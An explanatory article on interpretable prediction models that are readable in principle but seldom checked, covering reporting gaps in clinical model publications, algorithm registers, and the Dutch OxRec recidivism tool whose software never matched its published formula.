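# Models that are interpretable in principle but never inspected

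## What makes a model interpretable in principle, and what would inspecting it involve?

An interpretable model is a predictive model simple enough in form for a person to follow how it turns inputs into an output. Doctors use such models to estimate the chance of a heart attack, lenders use them to score applicants, and courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Some are short enough to fit on an index card. People who prefer these models usually argue that anyone can check them, but a model can be interpretable even if no one has checked it.

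*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or if its owner keeps it secret. Either can be true without the other. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict re-arrest, is a black box because its formula is a trade secret. Based on its documentation, Rudin thinks people could interpret it if they were allowed to see it.

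### The kinds of model

There is no agreed test of interpretability. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026), researchers generally consider scores, regression formulas, rules and decision trees comprehensible as long as the number of parameters is limited.

The points score is the easiest interpretable model to use. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reproduces one that screens for obstructive sleep apnea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. A patient gets 4 points for being 60 or older, 4 for high blood pressure, 2 for a body mass index of at least 30, and another 2 if the index is at least 40, and loses 6 for being female. A total above 1 is a positive screen. A 65-year-old woman with high blood pressure and an index of 32 scores 4 + 4 + 2 − 6 = 4, which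 is positive. Without high blood pressure, she would score 0, which is negative.

A points score is a special case of the sparse linear model, a weighted sum of a small number of inputs. In general, the weights in a sparse linear model don't have to be whole numbers, and a function often converts the sum into a probability. In logistic regression, the sum is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability that the event happens to the probability that it doesn't. A log-odds of z corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so 0 means 50% and −2 means about 12%.

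A rule list is an ordered series of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies gives the prediction. Rudin gives one for predicting arrest within two years. Its rules, in order, predict arrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and anyone with more than three priors. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions (splits) in which each branch ends in a prediction (a leaf). Each path from the top of the tree to a leaf is one rule, so anyone can rewrite a tree as a rule list.

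Tree ensembles combine the outputs of many trees. A random forest averages them, and gradient boosting adds them up. A person could read any single tree, but the prediction depends on all of them, and Rudin counts ensembles among the complex models. Ensembles are popular because they predict well. Vidal and Ferry write that single trees are rarely competitive on complex tasks, although Rudin and colleagues hold that a fully optimized single tree can match an ensemble on many problems.

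The generalized additive model, or GAM, allows more flexibility than a weighted sum and still keeps the inputs apart. It has the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

where E[y] is the expected outcome, g is a fixed conversion such as the log-odds, and each f is a curve for one input. Because the curves simply add, a reader can plot each one and see, for example, how predicted diabetes risk changes with blood glucose. If every curve is a step function with a few whole-number steps, the GAM is a points score.

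Developers have to work to keep any of these models small. Rudin describes training as a search for the model that minimizes

(share of training cases the model gets wrong) + λ × (size of the model)

where size means the number of rules, leaves or nonzero weights. With λ set at 0.01, an extra rule earns its place only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. Older methods, which add conditions one at a time and never revisit a bad choice, might use 200 conditions where 5 would predict equally well. Both results are rule lists or trees, and only one of them is pleasant to read.

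### Three senses of transparency

Lipton (2018), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, separates three things that people may mean when they call a model transparent.

- Simulatability is about the whole model. A person can take the inputs and the parameters and, in a reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the prediction.
- Decomposability is about the parts. Each input, weight and calculation has a plain meaning, as when a tree's split separates patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150 from the rest.
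- Algorithmic transparency is about the training method. For a linear model, one can prove that training settles on a single solution. Deep learning offers no such guarantee.

The kinds of model described above do not always have all of these properties. Lipton warns that a linear model with enough inputs, an unwieldy rule list or a deep decision tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network, because such a model is too large for anyone to hold in mind or step through. Linear models built on heavily engineered inputs also lose decomposability, since a weight explains little when its input is hard to understand.

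He also notes that simulatability can refer to the size of the model or to the computation needed for one prediction, which differ greatly for trees. A loan officer can correctly explain one refusal by following a single path through an enormous tree, but someone looking for faults has to read the other branches too. Algorithmic transparency helps even less with finding faults, because a proof that training has a unique solution doesn't show whether someone later copied a weight incorrectly.

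### Rudin's claim

Rudin's essay is the best-known statement of the case for interpretable models. She argues that for high-stakes decisions, such as those in medicine or criminal justice, organizations should use inherently interpretable models instead of black boxes with after-the-fact explanations. Much of her argument is that interpretable models are easier to check. People can more easily detect and debate bias in a model they can read. If COMPAS were open, a judge could see that it ignores the seriousness of the current crime. COMPAS also needs more than 130 inputs, so if 1% of entries were mistyped, more than half of all completed surveys would contain at least one error. Such errors would be much less likely in a model with three or four inputs.

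These are claims about what people would be able to see. Rudin and colleagues are careful about this in their later survey, writing that interpretable models "permit a decision of trust, rather than trust itself." Rudin also suggests a possible mandate that would prohibit deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model existed. This rule would govern which model is chosen but wouldn't require anyone to read it. Whether the claim still holds when nobody reads the model is a separate question, and the answer depends partly on how often people read such models and how well reading them works.

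### From a readable form to a corrected fault

Between a model that someone could read and a fault that someone has fixed, at least four things have to happen.

Inspecting a model requires its owner to disclose it, but companies often want their interpretable models kept secret. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) presents a method that gives each rejected applicant a true reason while revealing as little as possible of the underlying rule. If the rule is "refuse anyone with income below $5,000", the applicant may be told that the reason was an income below $5,000 and an age of 20 or under. This explanation is faithful in the paper's sense because it contains every condition of the real rule, but the applicant could not learn from it that age made no difference. Anyone outside the company would need a great many such explanations to inspect the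 model.

Disclosure also has to cover the definitions of the inputs, including their units. Wilkinson, Yi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Correction* that they had fitted a diabetes model to blood glucose in milligrams per deciliter, but the published article converted the glucose values to SI units without changing the coefficients. Every coefficient was public, but a reader who followed the article would enter a glucose value of about 5.5 where the coefficient required about 100, and would get the wrong answer.

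Then someone has to read the model. Kemper and Kolkman (2019), in *Transparent to whom?*, argue that an organization can release all its documentation, procedures and code and still not be transparent if the relevant audience does not understand the material. They argue that accountability needs a critical audience with an interest in looking. Ananny and Crawford, in *Seeing without knowing*, similarly argue that being able to see a system is not the same as being able to know how it works and govern it. Both arguments are conceptual, so how often such an audience exists remains an empirical question.

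The reader also has to interpret the model correctly, which can be hard even with a short formula. In Lipton's example, the weight that links vaccination to the risk of flu may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or immune deficiency. Frail people are more likely to get the vaccine and more likely to fall ill, so in a model with no input for frailty, vaccination can stand in for it and get a positive weight. A reader who "corrected" that sign would damage a model that worked as its developers intended. But a reader who knows this may also accept a sign that really is a typing error.

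Finally, someone has to act on the findings. US bank regulators use the term "effective challenge" for critical review that leads to changes. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), reviewers should have expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organization to bring about change. An outside researcher may well have the expertise and independence but is less likely to have the standing.

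### Four checks, and one wrong sign

"Checking a model" can refer to several different activities, and a fault that one of them exposes can pass straight through another.

- Reading the formula: someone looks at each term and asks whether its sign, size and inputs make sense, and whether anything important is missing.
- Comparing the code with the formula: someone establishes that the software computes what the document sets out, including the way it fetches and converts the inputs. Any difference is an implementation error.
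- Validating on data: analysts compare predictions with what actually happened. External validation does this with data from other people, places or times.
- Examining effects on people: someone looks at the decisions that follow from the predictions, such as who gets a treatment or a loan, and at what becomes of those people.

Analysts can validate a black box and study its effects using only its outputs. They need access to the model itself to read the formula and compare it with the code, and these are the checks that an interpretable form is supposed to make easy. The bank guidance similarly distinguishes a model's "conceptual soundness" from "outcomes analysis", though it treats both as part of validation.

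An invented example shows how the checks differ. Suppose a hospital estimates the risk of a complication after surgery with the formula

log-odds = −2.0 + 0.8A + 0.6B − 0.5C

where A, B and C equal 1 if the patient has a certain feature and 0 otherwise. A and B are illnesses that raise the risk, and C is a drug that lowers it. For a patient with all three, the log-odds are −2.0 + 0.8 + 0.6 − 0.5 = −1.1, which is a risk of 25%. Now suppose the programmer types the last sign as a plus. The log-odds become −0.1 and the software returns 47.5%.

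| Patient has | Risk by the formula | Risk by the software |
|---|---|---|
| C only | 7.6% | 18.2% |
| A and C | 15.4% | 33.2% |
| B and C | 13.0% | 28.9% |
| A, B and C | 25.0% | 47.5% |
| A and B, no C | 35.4% | 35.4% |

Nothing about the output looks odd. A probability of 47.5% is ordinary for a patient with two illnesses, the program does not crash, and every patient without C gets the right answer.

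Comparing the code with the published formula line by line would reveal this fault. So would working out one case by hand and checking it against the software's output, but only if the patient has C, because the fault doesn't affect the other results. Reading the formula alone would not reveal the fault, because the formula is correct.

Validation might catch the error, but not if the analysts run their own correct copy of the formula, which the hospital does not use. They have to test the risks that the software actually produced, which will be too high for patients with C. They may still have to look at those patients separately, because if one patient in twenty has C, the error raises the average prediction across all patients by at most 1.1 percentage points.

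Suppose the hospital postpones surgery whenever the risk exceeds 30%. No patient with C would wait under the correct formula, but the software delays surgery for patients with A and C, whether or not they have B. Someone reviewing the postponements could notice the pattern, but it would look the same if C really were dangerous, so someone would still have to read the code to find the plus sign.

Comparing the code with the document won't reveal an error in the document itself. If a programmer faithfully copies a misprinted formula, the code matches it, and finding the error is left to a reader who knows what the sign should be. In *Correction*, ten Haaf, Jeon and colleagues (2020) reported that their description of an existing lung cancer model had plus and minus signs reversed in the terms for smoking and age. Common sense would have been little help to a reader, because one of the affected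 terms multiplies 0.00017069483 by the cube of a smoking measure minus 40, and few people have a view on whether such a quantity should be added or subtracted.

A fault can also lie in how software supplies a formula's inputs. QRISK2 is a calculator that British family doctors have used to estimate a patient's ten-year risk of heart attack or stroke. In April 2016 TPP, the supplier of the SystmOne records software, found errors in how its built-in version mapped codes from the medical record, according to an NHS letter reproduced in Pulse, a magazine for family doctors. Scores since 2009 may have been wrong. Reading the QRISK2 formula would not have revealed the errors, because the formula gave correct scores when doctors cleared the form and typed in the values themselves, or used the online version. The regulator, the MHRA, said that the errors could have raised or lowered a score and that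 the overall risk to patients was low. Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016) gives the scale in its title.

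## Are interpretable models published in full, and does anyone check them afterwards?

Outsiders can look for faults like these only if the developers have published the model. The best evidence of how often developers do so comes from medicine, because researchers there usually announce a new prediction model in a journal article, and reviewers have examined large samples of those articles.

Researchers have published more articles on clinical prediction models than one person could read. Arshi, Wynants and colleagues (2025), in *Number of Publications on New Clinical Prediction Models*, screened a random 10,660 of the 5.7 million results of a literature search covering 1995 to 2020. They found 222 articles that developed a clinical prediction model, 109 of them by regression, the usual way to fit a weighted sum. They estimated that about 83,000 regression articles were published in those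 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 65,000 to 100,000. Extrapolating the trend to 1950–2024 gave about 157,000, or 248,000 counting every kind of model. A person who read one regression article every working day would need about 260 years to get through even the low estimate of 65,000.

### What the articles leave out

Since January 2015, medical researchers have had a 22-item checklist for articles about prediction models, called TRIPOD (Transparent Reporting of a multivariable prediction model for Individual Prognosis Or Diagnosis). Under item 15a, authors should present the full model, meaning every regression coefficient plus the intercept (or, for a model that predicts the time until an event, the baseline survival).

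Heus, Damen and colleagues (2018), in *Poor reporting of multivariable prediction model studies*, assessed reporting in articles published just before the checklist came out, in high-impact journals across 37 clinical fields. Only 17% of the 127 models to which item 15a applied met it. Many articles left out the intercept.

The intercept is the number the sum starts from, such as the −2.0 in the invented surgery formula. If the hospital published every number except the intercept, readers could still see that illness A raises the risk and drug C lowers it, and could object if a sign looked wrong, but they couldn't work out a patient's risk. For a patient with A and B, the two weights add up to 1.4, which means a risk of 35% if the intercept is −2.0 and 7% if it is −4.0. Readers therefore couldn't check the hospital's software by working out a case by hand, and other researchers couldn't test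 the model's probabilities on new patients.

In the random sample of 109 regression articles, 37 (34%) printed the formula with its intercept. Arshi, Cowley and colleagues (2025), in *External validation, impact assessment and clinical utilization of clinical prediction models*, followed the same articles over time and report that 27 offered the model in another form, such as a points score or a nomogram (a chart for adding up the risk with a ruler), so at least 45 gave readers neither. The rise from 17% to 34% is not a sign of progress, because half of the 109 articles date from 2013 or earlier. Heus and colleagues also included studies that add one new input to an existing model, whose authors may see less reason to print the full model.

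Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues (2022), in *Completeness of reporting of clinical prediction models developed using supervised machine learning*, applied the checklist to 152 articles from 2018 and 2019, excluding those that used only regression. Of the 116 articles to which the item applied, 6 gave the full specification. Neural networks can't be printed as a formula, which may explain some of the omissions, but a small decision tree fits in a figure. The single decision tree was the technique that came first most often in these articles (10.1%, or about 15 articles), slightly ahead of random forests. Even if all six full specifications were trees, most of the trees probably never appeared in full. Another 31 of the 152 articles explained how to apply the model to new patients, often with a scoring rule or an online calculator. A calculator lets people use a model and test its predictions,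 but they can't read the model unless the calculator also shows the formula.

Reviews published since 2025 do not clearly show that disclosure has improved overall. In *Mortality Risk Prediction Models for People With Kidney Failure*, 28 of 50 studies failed the model-specification criteria of TRIPOD+AI, a newer version of the checklist that also covers machine learning. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit Sepsis* rates the reporting as good in 41 of 75 studies, but many gave too little information to reproduce the model. For COVID-19, *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* reports average adherence of 38% for the simpler, conventional statistical models and 28% for machine learning, although the reviewers used different versions of the checklist for the two groups.

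Some fields look much better. In *Risk prediction models for cardiac rupture after acute myocardial infarction*, overall adherence was 74%, and every study gave guidance on using its model. All 28 studies in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Sexual Health and Dysfunction* met the criterion for model specification. That is hard to believe for machine-learning studies, and the reviewers may have accepted a description of the model in place of the model itself. A review of one field also can't show a trend. *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty*, on joint replacement, cites a comparison over time by Singh and colleagues, but that comparison covers only abstracts. No abstract from either of the two 18-month periods met all four of the criteria they checked.

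### What happens after publication

Arshi and colleagues searched for every article up to February 2022 that cited one of the 109, and looked for external validation and impact assessment. Impact assessment tests whether using the model improves decisions, patients' health or costs. They also asked the original authors whether anyone had used the model in clinical practice. They heard back about 34 articles, and for 17 the answer was yes.

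| | All 109 articles | The 17 in clinical use |
|---|---|---|
| Printed the formula with its intercept | 37 (34%) | 5 (29%) |
| Offered another form, such as a points score | 27 (25%) | 5 (29%) |
| External validation in the original article | 14 (13%) | 2 (12%) |
| External validation afterwards | 18 (17%) | 4 (24%) |
| Impact assessment afterwards | 1 (1%) | 0 |
| Mention in a guideline or consensus statement | 9 (8%) | 4 (24%) |
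| Inclusion in a later review | 35 (32%) | 5 (29%) |

At least 7 of the 17 models in clinical use came from articles that gave neither a complete formula nor a substitute for one. Doctors may have received those models in other ways, since some came with software, charts or training. But a doctor who consulted the article to see how the model worked would not have found enough information.

Of the 66 validation articles the team found, 25 were of a single model. Of the 18 models validated after publication, 10 had at least one validation by people who had not developed the model. Only one model had its impact assessed, in two studies. Both were favorable, but neither was a controlled experiment.

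These figures are uncertain. Four validations among only 17 models in use are compatible with a true share of about 10% to 47%. Only 31% of authors replied, and those whose models were in use may have been more likely to reply, which would exaggerate how often doctors use such models. The team cites estimates that citation searches find between 20% and 54% of relevant articles, so it used two databases and checked references by hand. Even if the search missed half of the validated models, about two-thirds of the 109 would have had no validation after publication. For comparison, the team cites Siontis and colleagues, who found a higher ten-year rate, 38% against 16%, but for a selected group of models from before 2010. Hospitals may also test models on their own patients without publishing the results, and a literature search can't detect those tests.

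Publishing a model in usable form seems to make later validation more likely. Articles that did so had their models validated at about four times the rate of the others (hazard ratio 4.25, 95% confidence interval 1.6 to 11.2). The original study's size and its reporting of accuracy made no clear difference. The fourfold difference is the most direct evidence that disclosure leads to checking, but the team ran the analysis after seeing the data, and it rests on 18 validated models. Authors who print their formula may also promote it more. Still, outsiders can't easily test a formula they don't have, so at least part of the effect is probably real.

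Analysts who validate a formula have to enter it into their own software, so they handle every coefficient and might notice an odd one, but they can finish without asking whether the signs make sense. The 17% is therefore not an estimate of the share of models that someone has inspected. The true share could be higher, because a doctor who works through a formula and finds nothing wrong has nothing to publish, or lower, because some validators look only at the output. Publishing a formula also doesn't guarantee that anyone will read it carefully. OxRec, a published formula for predicting reoffending, stayed wrong for seven years.

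### What practitioners use interpretability for

Companies rarely publish their models, so evidence about them comes mostly from interviews and surveys. For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), Hong, Hullman and Bertini interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies in fields such as banking, health care and transportation. Some worked with interpretable models and others with black boxes.

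Several interviewees described models actually being inspected. Hong and colleagues use the term "model breakers" for the domain experts, product managers and auditors who look for problems in someone else's model. In heavily regulated industries, some developers and auditors jointly write a document explaining each input and why it carries no legal risk. A data scientist in health care said that when people in different roles discussed a model, "sometimes we realize that certain features are maybe not properly coded." The head of a machine-learning team found that much of what people wanted from a model came down to simple expectations, for example that a higher grade should never count against an applicant. Her team built those expectations into the model as constraints, which guaranteed them without anyone having to read the whole model.

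Other interviewees described the opposite. One recalled asking a colleague to look over all the parameters before a model went into use, who replied that they should just use the same ones as last time. A few implied that including some form of interpretability could reassure people by signaling due diligence, regardless of what it explained. The interviews can't show how common either behavior is, because Hong and colleagues recruited through acquaintances and sought people who already had experience with interpretability. Companies where nobody looks at the model were unlikely to be in the sample.

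For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 50 people in roughly 30 organizations. They focused on software that explains single predictions, often from models too complex to read. The main users were engineers who wanted to find out why a model performed badly or whether its most important inputs made sense. People affected by the decisions seldom saw the explanations. One research scientist said that senior managers strongly encouraged explainability and that it sometimes became a checkbox. None of the interviewees had deployed an explanation of a whole model, which would have been the closest equivalent to reading an interpretable model in full.

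Financial organizations, by contrast, told Bhatt and colleagues that regulation required an internal audit of every machine-learning model they deployed, so their risk and legal teams had to review each one. Elsewhere, organizations tended to treat domain experts' judgment as the standard an explanation should meet. This is a good way to catch a model that relies on a coincidence in its data, but it can also lead a team to "correct" a weight that belongs in the model, as in the flu vaccination example.

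A newer survey, reported in *Position* (2026), a paper on the foundations of explainability research, asked about checking more directly. Of the 43 researchers and practitioners surveyed, 18 said they used inherently interpretable models, and 9 used nothing else. When asked how they had evaluated the correctness of their explanations, some of those nine answered that the model was inherently interpretable. This is a reasonable answer, because the explanation of an interpretable model is the model itself, so the two can't disagree. But the model may still be wrong, since even a formula with a reversed sign explains its own predictions perfectly. Nine people are too few to support a general claim, but the answer shows how easily someone can treat interpretability as a check that has already taken place.

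### What published decision trees reveal

In *Governance by Evidence*, Veskoukis and Kalles (2025) examined how often decision trees rely on types of data that privacy law regulates, such as health records or information about children. They collected 4,686 journal articles on decision trees from 12 sectors and used a language model to pick out the inputs named in each abstract. After validation, 596 articles (13%) remained, with 1,749 different inputs. Health care accounted for more than half of the inputs that fell under one of the EU or US privacy laws they considered.

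The 13% is not a disclosure rate, since an article can list its inputs in the main text rather than the abstract. When a person checked a sample, about a quarter of the articles that the software had accepted did not name valid inputs in their abstracts, and the software had missed about a quarter of those that did. To correct for these and other errors, the researchers cut their count of regulated inputs, matched to the laws that cover them, from 2,329 to 967.

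The study shows that an outsider can raise a privacy question without seeing the model. A list of inputs is enough to ask whether a school should be using data about a child's behavior at all. But the list doesn't show where the tree splits on that data or which children end up in which leaf. Veskoukis and Kalles note that people often choose decision trees because the structure appears easy to inspect, but their own method didn't require looking at a tree.

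### Public registers and who reads them

Governments have begun to publish registers of the algorithms they use. Amsterdam and Helsinki published the first city registers in September 2020, and the Netherlands launched a national one in December 2022. Citizens could in principle use these to find models to inspect. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) compares 8,368 records covering 72 countries and sorts the information that registers are meant to contain into 23 fields. The field closest to the model itself is whether the source code is available. Most registers describe what a system does and who runs it, but they rarely include fields for risks, appeals, the legal basis or external evaluation. Registers with more fields often have many blank entries.

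Das and Guha distinguish between information missing because a register's form has no field for it and information missing because an agency failed to supply it. Pressing agencies to complete their forms would fill the blanks, but if the form has no field for a formula, even a complete entry won't give one to someone hoping to inspect the model.

Algorithm registers may leave out simple models altogether. Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato (2026), in *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?*, point out that European Commission guidelines give linear and logistic regression as examples of systems that are not AI. A register that adopts the definition in the EU's AI Act could therefore omit a scoring formula that decides who is eligible for a benefit, even though it would be among the easiest entries for a citizen to check. Officials also choose what to include. According to Cath and Jansen, whom Peljto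 and colleagues cite, the early Amsterdam and Helsinki registers covered mostly uncontroversial uses and left out sensitive ones such as detecting welfare fraud.

The best evidence on who reads registers comes from a Dutch study by Nieuwenhuizen, which Peljto and colleagues summarize. More than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing, and only 5% of entries included an assessment of effects on fundamental rights. Oversight authorities and civil society watchdogs, the critical audience that Kemper and Kolkman describe, told her the information was of limited use to them.

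Nieuwenhuizen also found that registration has a benefit that doesn't depend on outside readers, because filling in an entry made civil servants think about whether the system was justified, what its legal basis was and how they were managing the risks. She calls registration a "meaningful box-ticking exercise". The agency that runs the system therefore does examine it, but examines its purpose and legality more than its formula.

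Model cards do a similar job for individual models. They are short documents that developers publish alongside a model to describe its purpose, performance and limits. Researchers have mostly studied the cards on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. In *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), more than 90% of 100 cards described the model's architecture and how its developers had measured performance, but only about 20% covered interpretability. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) reports significant gaps in mandatory sections and only a weak link between how complete a card is and how well the model performs. The most popular models come with better cards. *Learning From the Best* (2026) examined 18 of these cards closely and found that 12 discussed intended use, limitations, risks or misuse.

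*What's documented in AI?* (2024) analyzed 32,000 model cards and found that popular models also have longer cards. This might mean that users read the cards and prefer well-documented models, or only that the organizations behind popular models have more time for writing. Anyone can download the complete weights of many neural networks on Hugging Face, although no one could follow the model by reading them. In medicine, many formulas that would take a few minutes to read were never published.

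### Interpretable to the owner, hidden from everyone else

Medical researchers usually seem to leave out the formula through neglect, but other owners hide theirs on purpose. Idaho, for instance, claimed that a formula it used to set disability-care budgets was a trade secret. Zhong and colleagues argue that a lender's model loses its competitive value if rivals can copy it, and that an interpretable model is especially easy to copy because every accurate explanation reveals part of the rule. They fear that lenders who can't protect interpretable models will keep using black boxes and give applicants unreliable explanations.

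Their method pads the real rule with extra conditions, chosen so that the finished explanation fits as few other people as possible. Formally, it minimizes

number of people who meet (the real rule + the added conditions)

while keeping the number of added conditions below a set limit. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 past applicants had incomes below $5,000, and that only 12 of those were also aged 20 or under with savings below $5,000. An explanation that gives all three conditions reveals how the lender would treat those 12 people, where the bare rule would have revealed how it would treat all 200. The fastest version of the method adds one condition at a time, always the one that excludes the most remaining people, and usually takes less than a tenth of a second. A mathematical guarantee ensures that it excludes at least 63% as many people as the best possible choice would.

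Zhong and colleagues tested the method on three credit datasets against simulated attackers, who could submit up to 2,000 made-up applications and use the answers to build a copy of the model. On two of the datasets, these copies were generally less accurate than copies built when the lender disclosed its bare rules. In some tests, the explanations helped attackers barely more than no explanation. The advantage was less clear on the third dataset.

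The lender's staff, or a regulator with access to the rules, can still read them, but applicants are in a weaker position. Zhong and colleagues suggest that applicants could use the explanations to verify their data, to appeal if the model's logic seems faulty, or to consider legal action. Verifying data should work well, since someone who earns $50,000 will notice if the lender has recorded an income below $5,000. Challenging the logic is much harder, because an applicant who can't tell the real conditions from the padding might complain of age discrimination by a rule that ignores age.

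## How did a published recidivism formula stay wrong for seven years?

The Dutch probation service began using OxRec, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool, to predict reoffending in April 2018. The OxRec formula is a weighted sum of 13 inputs, and since January 2019 anyone with a scientific calculator has been able to work out its scores from open-access papers. Seven years after the service adopted the tool, the Justice and Security Inspectorate, a government supervisor, compared the software with the published formula and found that they had never matched. It published its findings in February 2026 as *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms").

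Probation officers in the Netherlands work for three organizations. They advise prosecutors, judges and prisons about suspects and offenders, for example on whether treatment would lower the risk of a new offense. They have to fill in OxRec for every such recommendation, which they did about 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024.

### From 13 answers to a percentage

The officer enters the person's sex, age, marital status, education, employment, income and neighborhood, the length of any imprisonment, whether the current offense was violent, whether an earlier one was, and whether the person misuses alcohol, misuses drugs or has mental health problems. In the version for violent reoffending, being a woman subtracts 1.364 from the total and misusing drugs adds 0.4117. The software converts the total into the probabilities of reoffending within one and two years, both for violent offenses and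 for any offense.

The weights come from Sweden, where Fazel, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *The prediction of violent reoffending on release from prison*, fitted them to records of prisoners released between 2001 and 2009. Before the Dutch service adopted the tool, it asked the developers to test it on Dutch data. Fazel, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction of violent reoffending in prisoners and individuals on probation*, used 9,072 released prisoners and 6,329 people on probation, and found that the Swedish version predicted far too much reoffending. Within two years, 44% of the Dutch prisoners had reoffended, compared with 59% of the Swedish ones. The researchers kept the Swedish weights and changed how the total becomes a probability, separately for prisoners and non-prisoners. For any reoffending within two years, the results were

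prisoners: risk = 1 − 0.4450^exp(0.8604 × T)

non-prisoners: risk = 1 − 0.5612^exp(0.7741 × T)

where exp(x) means e to the power x, and T is the sum of the weights minus a constant of about 0.04. When T is 0 the exponent is 1, so the risk is 55.5% for a prisoner and 43.9% for a non-prisoner. The prisoner formula gives the higher figure because former prisoners reoffend more often. The software labels a risk below 30% low and a risk of 50% or more high, with medium in between. For violent reoffending the limits are 10% and 30%.

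The formula was fully disclosed, but readers needed both papers. The first contains the weights, and the second, published nine months after the software went into use, contains the Dutch conversion.

### Three faults in the software

The Inspectorate read the program code, the functional design and the version history. It found three implementation errors, all present since 2018.

- The software used the non-prisoner formula for prisoners and the prisoner formula for everyone else. This made prisoners' risks too low and other people's too high.
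- It treated prisoners who had served less than six months as non-prisoners.
- For general reoffending, it added 0.512 for drug misuse instead of the published 0.571, which made drug users' risks too low.

For short-term prisoners, the first two errors cancelled out. The software misclassified them as non-prisoners but, because the formulas were swapped, gave them the prisoner formula, which was the right one. Prisoners who had served less than six months made up 76% of the prisoners in the Dutch validation sample. A programmer who corrected only the swap would have given all of them the wrong formula.

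The wrong drug weight can move a prisoner who misuses drugs from high risk to medium. Suppose he has served a year in prison and his correct total is T = −0.15. Then exp(0.8604 × −0.15) is 0.879, 0.4450 to that power is 0.491, and his risk is 1 − 0.491, or 50.9%, which is high. Using 0.512 instead of 0.571 lowers T by 0.059 to −0.209. The two intermediate values become 0.835 and 0.508, and his risk becomes 49.2%, which is medium. The error is less than two percentage points, so it moves a prisoner from high to medium only if his correct risk is between 50% and about 51.8%.

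The swap does much more. The table shows each error separately and then both together, for this man and for a non-prisoner with the same total. (It holds T fixed for simplicity, although the non-prisoner formula leaves out length of imprisonment.)

| | Prisoner, one year served | Non-prisoner |
|---|---|---|
| Published formula | 50.9% (high) | 40.2% (medium) |
| Wrong drug weight only | 49.2% (medium) | 38.8% (medium) |
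| Swapped formulas only | 40.2% (medium) | 50.9% (high) |
| Both errors, as in the software | 38.8% (medium) | 49.2% (medium) |

The prisoner's risk comes out 12 points too low. The non-prisoner's is 9 points too high, but he ends up in the right category because the wrong drug weight happens to bring his risk back below 50%. None of these percentages looks odd, just as the results of the invented surgery formula didn't look odd when a sign was mistyped.

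### Problems that correct software would have kept

The Inspectorate also objected to how the service had adapted the model. These are problems of method that even a perfect copy of the Dutch formula would have had.

The weights are still based on data about Swedish prisoners from 16 to 24 years ago, but the service applied them to Dutch suspects, some of whom had not been convicted. The definitions of 11 of the 13 inputs had also changed. For example, the Swedish data counted people as employed if they did at least four hours of paid work a month, while Dutch officers also counted volunteering and looking after children. A weight estimated for one definition may be wrong for another, and the model did sort people less well in the Netherlands. A randomly chosen reoffender scored higher than a randomly chosen non-reoffender about 75% of the time in the Swedish study and 68% of the time in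 the Dutch one.

Fazel and colleagues had pointed out much of this themselves. They wrote that the definitions might explain part of the drop in performance, and that anyone using the tool on new cases should define the inputs more precisely. They did not re-estimate the individual weights, because the adjusted formulas already predicted about the right number of reoffenders overall. That is a reasonable standard for a validation study, but a formula can predict the right total and still overestimate or underestimate the risk for particular kinds of people.

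People with severe mental illness, such as psychosis, are the clearest example. The original model had an input for severe mental illness, but the Dutch validation data did not record it, so the researchers set it to "no" for everyone. The service then built the tool the same way, so officers could not enter the condition even when they knew about it. Since the condition raises the predicted risk, these people's scores were always too low.

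The service left out immigrant background to avoid discriminating by ethnicity. It instead gives everyone 30.75% of the weight for immigrants, because that was the share of immigrants among the Swedish prisoners. In the published formula this weight is negative, so an immigrant background slightly lowered the predicted risk. Other things being equal, leaving the question out therefore gave immigrants a slightly higher score than asking it would have.

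According to the Inspectorate, removing an input correctly requires estimating all the other weights again, because each weight depends on which other inputs are in the model. The service could have done this during the validation, or later with the data it had collected since 2018.

### How many scores were wrong?

The Inspectorate generated every possible combination of the inputs, just over 2.9 million, instead of recalculating real cases. It calculated the risk for each combination twice, once as the developers intended and once as the service's software did it. The comparison covers the software errors and the two missing inputs together.

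| | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Correct risk category | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Category too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Category too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Average underestimate | 4.9 points | 1 point |
| Average overestimate | 6.2 points | 0.8 points |

For general reoffending, 21% of the combinations were in the wrong category, and about two-thirds of those were placed too low. The errors were smaller for violent reoffending because the two formulas the software had swapped are more alike.

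Each combination counted once, however rare it is among real people. Half of the combinations describe women, although women made up 6% of the prisoners and 12% of the non-prisoners in the Dutch validation sample. The 21% is therefore a share of possible combinations, and multiplying it by 43,500 does not give the number of wrong categories in a year. The Inspectorate blurred this distinction when it wrote in its press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), that the risk had been wrong in roughly a quarter of recommendations.

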